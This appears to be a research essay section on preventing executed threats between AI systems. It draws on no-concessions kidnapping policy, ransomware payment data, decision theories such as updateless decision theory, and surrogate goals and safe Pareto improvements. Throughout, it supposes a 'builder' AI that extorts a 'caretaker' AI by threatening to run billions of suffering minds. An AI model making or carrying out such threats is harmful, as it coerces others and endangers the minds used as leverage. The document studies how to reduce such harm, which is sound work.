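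Any policy of refusing threats, partial or complete, leaves the threatener worse off than if the target had been willing to give in. A threatener facing a never-yield policy therefore has a reason to commit to carrying out its threat before the target can adopt the policy, or to avoid learning that the target has adopted it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) contrasts commitments never to give in with surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless without reducing the threatener's chance of getting what it wants.

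## What do hostage-taking and ransomware show about refusing to pay?

Over decades of extortion, some governments and companies have refused to pay and others have given in, which gives a rough idea of how a never-yield policy works in practice. Refusal may reduce the number of threats, but it may also lead threateners to carry out more of the threats they make. Hostages clearly fare worse when their governments refuse to pay, though policy may not be the only reason. The evidence that refusal prevents kidnappings is weaker.

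### Promising never to pay

The United States has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists since March 1973, when the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a RAND Corporation review, describes how President Nixon told a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard this on the news and within hours killed both diplomats and a Belgian official.

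The usual argument for the policy, like the caretaker's, is that kidnappers who expect to get nothing have no reason to kidnap anyone. Lapan and Sandler (1988) used game theory in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* to work out when a government would want to commit to the policy. Sandler and Arce (2003) explain the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely a hostage-taking attempt is to fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain on average. If they succeed, the government either concedes or refuses.

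In a simplified version, an attempt fails with probability f and then costs the terrorists c. If it succeeds, they gain G when the government concedes, which it does with probability p, and they gain A from publicity when it refuses. They attack when

(1 − f)(pG + (1 − p)A) > fc

For a government that never concedes, p is zero. If the terrorists care only about their demands, A is zero too, and they never attack. But if their gain from publicity is twice their loss from a failed attempt, they attack unless at least two-thirds of attempts fail, so only better protection can deter them.

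The government may also break its promise to refuse. It doesn't know in advance whom the terrorists will seize, and if the hostages are important enough, refusing may look worse than conceding. The Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986, and in 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized in Maalot. According to Sandler and Arce, only something like a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment would make a government keep its promise.

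Even a government that keeps its promise not to pay ransoms may not convince kidnappers that it won't pay. When a Syrian group released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after negotiations with Qatar, everyone involved denied that anyone had paid a ransom, but people speculated that the group had received something in return.

### How many kidnappings does refusal prevent?

Jenkins finds no clear effect in the raw numbers. According to a terrorism database at the University of Maryland, kidnappers seized 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 onwards. That is about eight a year, too few to show much about a policy. Many of the kidnappers also had no reason to care about the government's refusal to pay. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118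 of the kidnappings, and a gang that wants cash can get it from a family or an employer. The American government discourages such payments but doesn't stop them.

The same database lists 149 British, 143 French and 108 German cases. Britain and the United States refuse to pay, while France and Germany reportedly pay. The two countries that refuse have the most victims, but this may only be because more of their citizens are in dangerous places.

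Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked at changes over time instead of totals. Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate, and looks for dates when that rate shifted. They compared groups of countries that make concessions at different rates. Jenkins gives the share of cases in each group that ended in a concession:

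| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---:|---:|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that winning concessions encouraged terrorists to carry out 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013 as a whole, they estimate 26 to 57 percent. If they are right, kidnappers seized many Americans and Britons but would have seized far more had the US and British governments been readier to concede.

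The policies differed less in practice than on paper. Countries with a reputation for paying made concessions in fewer than a quarter of recorded cases, while kidnappers of Americans won some concession in about one case in ten, sometimes from another government. Secret payments could make the real difference larger or smaller. Jenkins also mentions another possible reason kidnappers seized more continental Europeans after 2001. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach.

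He considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. In 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. The next year, it released 40 for the German ambassador. Guerrillas seized the Swiss ambassador that December, and Brazil eventually released 70 prisoners to get him back. Argentina's government refused concessions, so guerrillas there turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected its officials at the expense of business executives.

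Uruguay also refused, but kidnappings continued there. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. RAND's researchers thought this was mainly because the governments had suppressed the kidnapping groups, often brutally, rather than because of their policies on concessions.

### What happens to the hostages

In March 2013 a militant group in Syria seized two aid workers travelling together, the Briton David Haines and the Italian Federico Motka, and held them in the same prison. Motka went free in May 2014, and four months later Islamic State beheaded Haines. Loertscher and Milton (2015) open *Held Hostage*, a study from the West Point military academy, with this case and note that press accounts gave nationality as the major difference between the two men.

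The pattern is similar in larger samples. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the American think tank New America, covers 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016.

| Nationality | Hostages | Murdered by captors | Share murdered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

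The contrast is sharper among hostages of jihadist groups. Eighty-one percent of those from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that these groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages.

They also found that nationality had little influence on whom these groups seized, because kidnappers often took whoever was within reach. In such cases, the target's policy matters only after the threatener has acted, so refusing to pay prevents few threats but can still lead to more executions.

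The policy may not explain the whole difference in deaths. Jihadist groups were especially hostile to the United States and Britain, which had invaded Iraq. France offers a partial test, because it tried to take a harder line after a failed rescue in 2010. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that. But some of those hostages died during rescue attempts or were killed in reprisal for them, and France continued to pay some ransoms.

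A rough calculation can combine the two effects. Suppose, in line with Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate, that a government that pays suffers 187 kidnappings for every 100 suffered by one that refuses. The 187 kidnappings would lead to about eight murders at the rate for other Westerners, while the 100 would lead to 18 at the American rate and ten at the British rate. This comparison assumes that refusal explains the whole difference in murder rates. If it explains only part, American and British hostages would still be murdered at a higher rate than other Westerners even if their governments paid. On these figures, refusal causes more deaths among American hostages than it prevents only if it accounts for more than about three-fifths of the difference between their murder rate and that of other Westerners. For British hostages, the threshold is about four-fifths.

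The calculation mixes different sets of data, and it leaves out people whom terrorists later kill in attacks funded by ransoms. Preventing those deaths is a separate reason to refuse, which American officials have come to emphasise. Still, the calculation shows that a policy can prevent many threats yet increase the number that threateners carry out.

### A law against paying

In March 1991 Italy passed a law that provided for freezing the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives, so that they could not pay. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, compiled a database to study how the country's wave of ransom kidnappings ended. Kidnappers seized an average of 46 people a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994, so most of the decline came before the law.

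Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid after 1991, some of them from secret state funds. They give more weight to political pressure and to changes in law enforcement, including armed action against kidnappers. In their data, 79 of 654 victims died, and the death rate did not change markedly over time, apart from a brief rise in 1989.

A ban on ransom payments could harm hostages even if families obey it. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2015) conclude in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but could have unintended effects on deaths and on how long kidnappers hold their victims. In *Understanding Ransom Kidnappings and Their Duration*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2014) examined every ransom kidnapping in Sardinia from 1960 to 2010 and found that policies meant to deter the crime had mixed effects on how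 long it lasted.

### More refusals and more attacks

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, threaten to publish stolen copies, or do both. Many more victims now refuse to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports estimates by Chainalysis, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, that 78.9 percent of victims paid in 2022, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28.8 percent in 2025. Yet the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50 percent in 2025.

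Taken at face value, these figures mean that refusals almost tripled in a year. For every 100 attacks in 2024 there were 150 in 2025, and the number of victims who refused rose from about 36 to about 107. Unless gangs became much less likely to follow through, they carried out far more threats. The figures are uncertain, however, because gangs can invent attacks, and a victim that pays quickly and quietly may never be counted.

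Estimates of how many victims pay also vary by source. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that a record low of 19 percent of victims paid in the second quarter of 2026, and 15 percent of those who suffered only data theft. These figures cover cases handled by Veeam's subsidiary Coveware, which advises victims, and aren't from a representative sample. The security company Sophos (2026) found that 48 percent of victims with encrypted data paid, as did 72 percent of state and local governments.

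Even a low payment rate can leave extortion profitable. In the third quarter of 2025, according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*, 23 percent of victims in Coveware's cases paid, and they paid $377,000 on average. Gangs therefore got about $87,000 per case, counting victims who paid nothing. In the second quarter of 2026, only 19 percent paid, but the average payment was about $1.9 million, so gangs got roughly $357,000 per case, about four times as much.

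A few very large payments explain most of that increase. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes them largely to a group that threatened to publish law firms' confidential files. Half of the victims who paid that quarter paid $150,000 or less. Other gangs rely on volume. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira group attacked record numbers of victims that summer, generally demanded less, and got an above-average share of them to pay.

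### Paying for a promise

Some victims refuse because they doubt that paying will prevent the harm. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Many advisers had expected LockBit to keep its promises because its future income depended on them. In June 2026 another gang stole data from the software company Klue, which purportedly paid to have it deleted. A second gang then turned out to have samples of the data and could go on threatening Klue's customers.

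A ransomware victim who pays for a decryption key can test it as soon as the gang sends it, but a victim who pays to have stolen files deleted can't confirm that the gang has deleted every copy. SC Media quotes Coveware's view that paying to stop stolen data from spreading has "de minimis to zero utility".

Kidnappers sometimes break their promises. One group seized Cesare Casella in northern Italy in 1988. After his family paid a billion lire that August, the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded two billion more. Casella freed himself in January 1990. In cases like these, refusing may add less harm than it seems to, because the threatener might carry out the threat even if the victim complies.

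### Which lessons apply to AI systems?

The caretaker might find it easier to deter threats than the United States has. The builder could inspect the caretaker before threatening it, whereas a kidnapper may not learn a hostage's nationality until after the kidnapping. The caretaker might also be able to bind itself to refuse, so that it could not change its mind when the stakes turned out to be high. But the builder could also bind itself to carry out its threat. Terrorists and ransomware gangs rarely have a way to do this, so their record is a poor guide to how often both sides would commit themselves and the threat would be carried out.

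Verifiable commitments would also make giving in more attractive. A company has to trust a gang to delete stolen files, but the caretaker could check that the builder's program will shut down once it has the ten data centres. If that persuaded the caretaker to give in more often, a smaller share of demands would end with the threat being carried out, but the caretaker could expect more demands.

Some reasons refusal fails among humans could also apply to AI systems. Terrorists who want publicity or revenge can gain from killing a hostage even if nobody pays, just as a spiteful AI could gain from carrying out its threat. Threateners may also move on to easier targets, as Argentina's guerrillas did. If the caretaker refused every demand, the builder might turn to a weaker system that also cared about digital minds.

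Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on ransoms does. That requires an authority stronger than the kidnappers, and there may be no such authority over two AI systems that together control most of the available resources.

Human targets have also had many chances to learn. Over about three years, companies went from mostly paying ransomware gangs to mostly refusing, after seeing what happened to other victims. A few powerful AI systems might face their first large threat without comparable experience, and a single mistake could harm more minds than all these crimes combined.

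## How much depends on the decision theory that AI systems follow?

An AI system facing its first large threat would have no experience to draw on, so it would have to work out its response by reasoning. That response may depend on its decision theory, its rule for choosing actions. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as an open question how agents with different decision theories would differ in making and attracting threats.

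Most of the discussion is about three theories:

- An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act that will have the best effects.
- An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. It treats its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world, including things that the choice can't affect.
- An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, works out which policy would have been best before it learned what situation it was in. It then does whatever that policy prescribes for the situation.

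### A threatener that can read the target's code

Suppose the builder has an exact copy of the caretaker's code and can run it to find out how the caretaker would respond to a threat. As before, the builder demands ten data centres, and the caretaker considers the threatened suffering as bad as losing 40. The builder starts the countdown only if the copy gives in, and then only the transfer of the ten centres can stop it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) analyses a case with the same structure, in which a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a stock-trading AI at least 150 million dollars unless it pays 100 million.

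Once the countdown is running, a causal caretaker gives in because it would rather lose 10 data centres than 40. An evidential caretaker also gives in, because it already knows about the countdown, and learning that it had refused would be worse news than learning that it had given in. The builder knows that the threat will work because the copy reasons the same way.

An updateless caretaker compares policies. If its policy is to give in, the builder threatens it and it loses ten data centres. If its policy is to refuse, the copy refuses too, so the builder makes no threat and the caretaker loses nothing. It would therefore refuse even if it saw the countdown running. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach the same result with a close relative of the updateless theory. They admit that it seems odd to refuse after the blackmail letter has arrived.

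### Committing in time

A causal caretaker can protect itself just as well if it acts early enough. Before the builder copies its code, the caretaker can rewrite that code so that it always refuses such threats. The copy will then refuse too, so the caretaker would give up almost ten data centres for the chance to make this change. Yudkowsky and Soares expect both causal and evidential agents to give up resources for such an opportunity.

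If the builder already has a copy of the original code, a causal caretaker's commitment comes too late. The builder can use the copy to predict whether the caretaker will rewrite itself, but the caretaker reasons that nothing it does now can change what the copy does. If it expects the copy to give in, it expects the countdown to start anyway, so it wants to be able to hand over ten data centres instead of losing 40. It would even give up almost 30 to avoid the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein call this retro blackmail and point out that anyone with the original code could attempt it.

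An updateless caretaker is safe from retro blackmail because it assumes that the copy will make the same decision it does. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote, nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to formalise that assumption. An evidential caretaker that hasn't yet heard from the builder should also bind itself, because choosing to do so would be strong evidence that the copy had chosen the same.

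Evidential agents have a weakness of their own. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading AI sees a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict what the AI will do, may send it a letter asking for 100 million. The letter explains that the researcher sends it only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. Paying would therefore prove that there is no scandal, so an evidential AI pays, although its payment has no effect on the scandal. On average, this policy costs it 99.6 million dollars more than refusing. Causal and updateless agents both refuse. But the researcher isn't threatening any harm, so this weakness would cost an evidential agent money without leading to an executed threat.

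### If the threatener makes mistakes

Real threateners would sometimes predict wrongly. Suppose the caretaker's policy is to refuse, but there is a chance e that the builder expects it to give in and threatens it anyway. If the demand is D and the harm to the target is H, refusing costs the target eH on average. Giving in costs it D, assuming that every threatener takes advantage. An updateless target therefore refuses only if

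e < D/H

In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands 1,000 dollars and threatens a million dollars of harm. Their agent refuses if the chance of a mistake is 0.09 percent, but would pay if it were above 0.1 percent. The caretaker's corresponding limit is 25 percent. If the builder committed ten data centres to the threat instead of two, the harm would be as bad as losing 200 data centres, and the caretaker's limit would fall to 5 percent.

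An updateless agent therefore won't necessarily refuse every threat. It is most willing to give in when the threatened harm is enormous compared with the demand. Even when refusing is its best policy, some threats may still be carried out against it. If the builder makes the larger threat and predicts wrongly 4 percent of the time, the caretaker refuses, because its average loss is then equivalent to eight data centres, whereas it would lose ten by giving in. The builder then carries out four threats per 100 encounters, each against ten billion minds.

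### When the threatener is updateless too

Now suppose the builder has no separate program and can call off its threat at any time. A builder that follows causal or evidential decision theory would then back down if the caretaker refused.

An updateless builder might carry out its threat even after the caretaker refuses. It follows the policy that would have been best before it knew how the caretaker would respond. If it expected more than one in six targets to give in to a threatener that never backs down, that policy is to make the threat and, if refused, run the minds, even though it then knows that this will gain it nothing. If it expected fewer targets to give in, it makes no threat. Updateless decision theory alone doesn't determine how many it should expect to give in.

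The table shows what happens if each side knows the other's theory and the caretaker hasn't bound itself in advance.

| | Causal or evidential caretaker | Updateless caretaker |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or evidential builder that can back down | Refuses, and the builder backs down | Refuses, and the builder backs down |
| Causal or evidential builder with an automatic program | Gives up ten data centres | Would refuse, so a builder that can predict this makes no threat |
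| Updateless builder | Gives up ten data centres | Depends on what each expected of the other |

The minds that the threats would harm are in most danger when both AI systems are updateless. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* compares them to two drivers in a game of Chicken who choose at the same moment, because neither system lets its choice depend on what it learns about the other's demand.

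Two agents that follow causal decision theory would be in the same position if they had bound themselves without looking at each other's commitments. So whether an agent is updateless may matter less than whether it lets its choice depend on the other agent's. In his 2026 bargaining model, DiGiovanni treats the decision to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment in itself.

### The argument that capable agents will converge

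Optimists about superintelligent systems argue that capable agents would come to make decisions in the same way and wouldn't benefit from extorting one another. An agent that gives in to threats loses resources, so it has a reason to start refusing them.

Two agents that reason alike might also avoid both standing firm. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who decide in separate rooms whether to cooperate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's. Agents that follow Yudkowsky and Soares's theory cooperate because each knows that the other will reach the same conclusion. If the caretaker and the builder were this similar, each could settle on a fair division, confident that the other would choose the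 same one.

It isn't clear that agents would end up with the same theory, though. Soares and Fallenstein favour the updateless approach but argue that a causal agent free to rewrite itself would not fully adopt it. The agent would change how it handles predictions that others make after the rewrite, but anyone with its old code could still use retro blackmail against it.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even agents that shared a decision theory might model a dispute differently or take different shortcuts in calculations too long to do in full. There may also be no single best way to bargain, because what works depends on the opponent. Of two highly capable AIs, one might learn to demand a lot because its early rivals usually backed down, while the other might learn to be cautious because its rivals retaliated. They could also disagree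 about what is fair, as in Kokotajlo's example of two systems that each judged bullying by a different bargaining solution.

Sharing a decision theory wouldn't make AI systems generous either. The essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* rejects the idea that an AI devoted to making paperclips would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. An AI's decision theory affects how it pursues data centres, but doesn't make it care about the minds it might run in them.

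### Does the better theory win?

The argument for convergence also assumes that agents that refuse do better by some measure of success. But whether they do depends on which cases are compared. Among caretakers that find the countdown running, those that give in lose 10 data centres and those that refuse lose 40. Across all encounters with an accurate predictor, those that refuse do better, because they receive no threats. The decision theories differ on which of these comparisons should guide a choice, so the results can't show which theory is right.

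*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues more broadly against choosing rules of rationality by asking which ones "win". Clifton and DiGiovanni think this either allows a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or relies on a measure of success that may have nothing to do with an agent's ultimate goals. They also think agents need some principles that aren't justified by performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses.

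Competition might still favour updateless agents if they reliably gained more resources. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* finds no clear reason to expect that they would, because a causal agent can commit in advance to any policy it expects to benefit from. Causal agents that can read each other's code can also cooperate, for example by running a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The essay also cites evidence that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a system through rewards, favour causal behaviour even when the system faces a predictor.

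Yudkowsky and Soares claim their theory does better only in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves. They haven't found a precise definition of fairness, but they say they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which their theory does worse than a rival.

### Commitments made in ignorance

An agent that rushes to commit may have inaccurate beliefs, or may not have thought of some important possibilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice, who is updateless, and a driver who can predict her perfectly. Alice loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she alone swerves. She adopts a policy of always driving on, because a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve. She hasn't considered that some drivers are "crazy" and drive on whatever she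 does. If she had thought of them and put the chance of meeting one above 10 percent, her best policy would have been to swerve whenever the other driver didn't.

Alice then sees the other driver coming straight at her and realises that he may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks how likely she should have thought crazy drivers were from the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If her answer is 50 percent, she would lose an average of 5 by driving on, so she swerves.

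A normal driver can exploit this by driving on just to make her think of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues find that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that looks best under its revised beliefs. They would accept some exploitation.

The caretaker would face the same choice if it had committed to refusing before thinking of threateners that ignore its policy. If it were closed-minded, two billion minds might suffer because of an oversight. If it were open-minded, an ordinary builder would have a reason to act like one that can't be deterred.

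### Threats between agents that never meet

In principle, an agent could also respond to a threat from someone it can never communicate with, such as an AI too far away for any signal to arrive. The distant AI would predict the agent's behavior and harm something the agent cares about if it predicted disobedience. A causal agent would ignore the threat, because nothing it does can affect the distant AI. An evidential agent might not, because its choice could be evidence of what the AI predicted. An updateless agent might not either, because its choice could correspond to the prediction.

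Such a threat would be hard to make because the distant AI can't announce its demand. The target would have to imagine the threatener and work out what it wants. Even then, an updateless target has the same reason to refuse the distant AI as it has to refuse the builder. Similar links might help distant agents cooperate. DiGiovanni mentions that an agent might commit to cooperating because it expects this to make it more likely that others have done the same.

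### Which parts of the case for prioritising threats survive?

The table shows when each step towards an executed threat is plausible under each theory. It leaves out spite and private information, which could lead to executed threats under any of the theories.

| | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener expects to gain | If it can bind itself and expects the target to give in | Same as causal | If it expects enough targets to give in |
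| The target refuses | If it bound itself in time or doubts the threat | Same as causal, though it may also bind itself after someone has copied its code | If it expected few threateners to misjudge or ignore its policy |
| The threatener follows through | Only if it bound itself | Only if it bound itself | If this policy looked best beforehand |
| Threats work without any contact | No | Possibly | Possibly |

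If AI systems follow causal or evidential decision theory, the case for prioritising threats depends heavily on whether they can make credible commitments. If they can't, threateners would usually back down. If they can, targets that hadn't committed to refusing would usually give in, and most of the threats carried out would come from disputes in which each side had committed without knowing that the other had.

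Updateless threateners can follow through without a device that commits them to it, so it is less reassuring that AI systems may be bad at building such devices. But if they expect nearly every target to refuse, they make no threats. That would weaken the case for prioritising threats, which depends first on threats being made. How much depends on what the systems believe about one another when they settle on their policies.

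## Can threats be redirected to harmless targets?

When a target refuses a threat, the harm that follows depends on what the threatener threatened to do. If the threatener could put the same pressure on the target by threatening to do something harmless, a refusal would hurt nobody. An agent's principal is the person or group it acts for. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the principal gives the agent so that others will threaten this goal instead of what the principal cares about.

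Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann published the first post about it in 2017 and coined the name "surrogate goals". In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he makes it, she is still alive. Formally, she replaces her utility function U, which measures how much she wants each outcome, with U + V, where V is a large penalty for the sphere.

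The caretaker's governments could make it object to a pointless calculation, such as working out the digits of one number over and over. It would consider two data centres doing this as bad as two data centres full of minds in agony. The builder could then demand ten of the caretaker's centres as before, but threaten to use its own two centres for the calculation. If the caretaker refused, the builder would waste two data centres and no minds would suffer.

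Suppose 5 percent of encounters end in an executed threat that does 100 units of harm, for an expected loss of 5 units per encounter. If 80 percent of those threats hit a worthless target instead, only 1 percent of encounters end in real harm, and the expected loss falls to 1 unit. Threateners carry out as many threats and win as many concessions as before.

### Why the threatener should lose nothing

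The caretaker might ignore threats to run the calculation, since the calculation does no damage. If it did, the builder would go back to making threats against minds. For the method to work, the caretaker must be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as it would have been to the original one.

If the two threats also take the same resources to carry out, the builder has no reason to prefer either and might still choose the suffering minds. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* therefore describes making the surrogate slightly more attractive to threaten. The caretaker might respond to 1.98 data centres of calculation exactly as it would to two data centres of suffering minds, which saves the builder a fiftieth of a data centre. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. The drawback is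 that the agent would then refuse more often when a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal.

Baumann recommends choosing a surrogate goal that changes the profitability of threats as little as possible. If a surrogate goal makes threats less profitable, threateners have a reason to punish agents that adopt it, and they would direct the punishment at the original goal. If it makes threats more profitable, it encourages extortion. Neutrality is hard to maintain because the resources needed to carry out a threat change over time. For example, better mining technology could make platinum spheres easier to produce. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate threat whose resource requirements rise and fall with those of the original threat. The pointless calculation does this fairly well, since both threats use the same machines.

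The surrogate goal should also not change the agent's ordinary behaviour, which is why Baumann chose something rare, a sphere of an exact size. Alternatively, the goal could apply only to spheres made to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from honest trade, which can be as hard as in the case of the photographer and the adulterous couple.

A threatener who wants more leverage might threaten the surrogate goal and the original goal at once. To discourage this, Baumann prefers a surrogate goal whose violation can be scaled up without limit, so that the threatener can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. He also considers a surrogate goal whose violation would be good by the agent's original values. For example, the caretaker might be built to object to the builder running two billion happy minds, but only in response to threats.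 Carrying out the threat would then do some good, though Baumann thinks this version is particularly fragile.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In economics, a Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An SPI is "safe" because the parties don't have to predict how the bargaining would have gone without it.

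The formal definition comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Several players each send a representative to play a game Γ for them. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives reach and u for the players' own payoffs. A modified game Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality must hold for every player. The improvement is strict if at least one player has some chance of doing better.

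In their example, two countries want the same desert because geologists have found oil there. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. If both commissions send armies to demand it, the countries fight a devastating war. The two parliaments can instead agree to bar the commissions from raising armies and instruct them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The table shows what the countries themselves get, with the first country's payoff first.

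| Commissions' choices | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same dilemma in both cases, because they still count a clash as −3. If they would have clashed while having armies, they will also clash without them, and the countries will get 1 each instead of a war. No country does worse in any row.

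This argument assumes two things about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and having such options doesn't affect their other choices. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption can fail when names matter. For example, people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place may both go to the most famous landmark, and renaming the streets would change where they go.

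Requiring an improvement to be safe can rule out deals that both players would prefer. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the representatives might always end up with either 4 for the first player and nothing for the second, or the reverse. If both results are equally likely, each player expects 2 and would prefer a guaranteed 3. But guaranteeing each player 3 isn't an SPI, because whoever would have got 4 would be worse off. Players who can predict the bargaining well may therefore have better options than an SPI.

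The commissions had to act on payoffs that their countries didn't share. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a method that doesn't change anyone's goals. The players first commit to particular actions and payments for each combination of meaningless tokens, then choose their tokens. In a version of Chicken where each driver loses 9 in a crash, this reduces the loss to 2. When only one driver swerves, the other still gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1. When both swerve, each gets 4 instead of 3. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so a driver who would have driven on has the same reason to do so now. The extra value comes from an outcome worth 8 in total, which the drivers would never have reached without the tokens.

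Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player, and found that token games with payments produced improvements substantially more often than earlier methods. In another scheme, the players sell an outsider a contract that pays out when their game ends badly, and they share the proceeds. This works in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't directly opposed. But if the caretaker and the builder owned most of the available resources, they might struggle to find an outsider rich enough for the contract to make a difference.

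### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents can also limit the damage after their demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 percent share, while the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause to its program that commits it to compete for control of the successor without a doomsday device if their demands clash and the other has a similar clause. They still demand 50 and 80 percent, so neither has given up any bargaining power. The simulated wars described earlier work the same way.

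*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether self-interested agents would add such clauses. In its model, players simultaneously submit computer programs, and each program can read the other before choosing an action. Each player submits the program that seems best given what it believes the other will submit. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the players can still make incompatible demands.

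The first result assumes that each player is certain nobody will treat it worse just for being willing to renegotiate. Adding the clause then can't hurt, because if the two programs propose the same improvement, both players do at least as well as before, and otherwise nothing changes. Players who choose to renegotiate whenever it doesn't make them worse off will therefore always add the clause.

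The proposals still have to match, which could reproduce the original dispute. In the second result, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under a similar assumption about punishment, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

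In the game of Chicken from Clifton's agenda, a crash gives each driver −10. The efficient outcomes are those without a crash, and the worst of them for each driver is swerving alone, which gives −1. If the drivers clash, the guarantee therefore reduces each one's loss from 10 to at most 1. The loss would still be at most 1 if a crash gave each driver −1,000,000.

Suppose the only efficient outcomes for the caretaker and the builder are those in which the caretaker hands over between zero and ten data centres and no minds suffer. The caretaker's guaranteed minimum is then a loss of ten centres instead of 40, and the builder's is a loss of none instead of two. They could reach this minimum if the caretaker permanently shut down ten centres and the builder left its own two alone. The caretaker would do no better than if it had given in, and the builder would do no better than if it had dropped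 its demand, so offering this settlement doesn't reward the other side for being stubborn.

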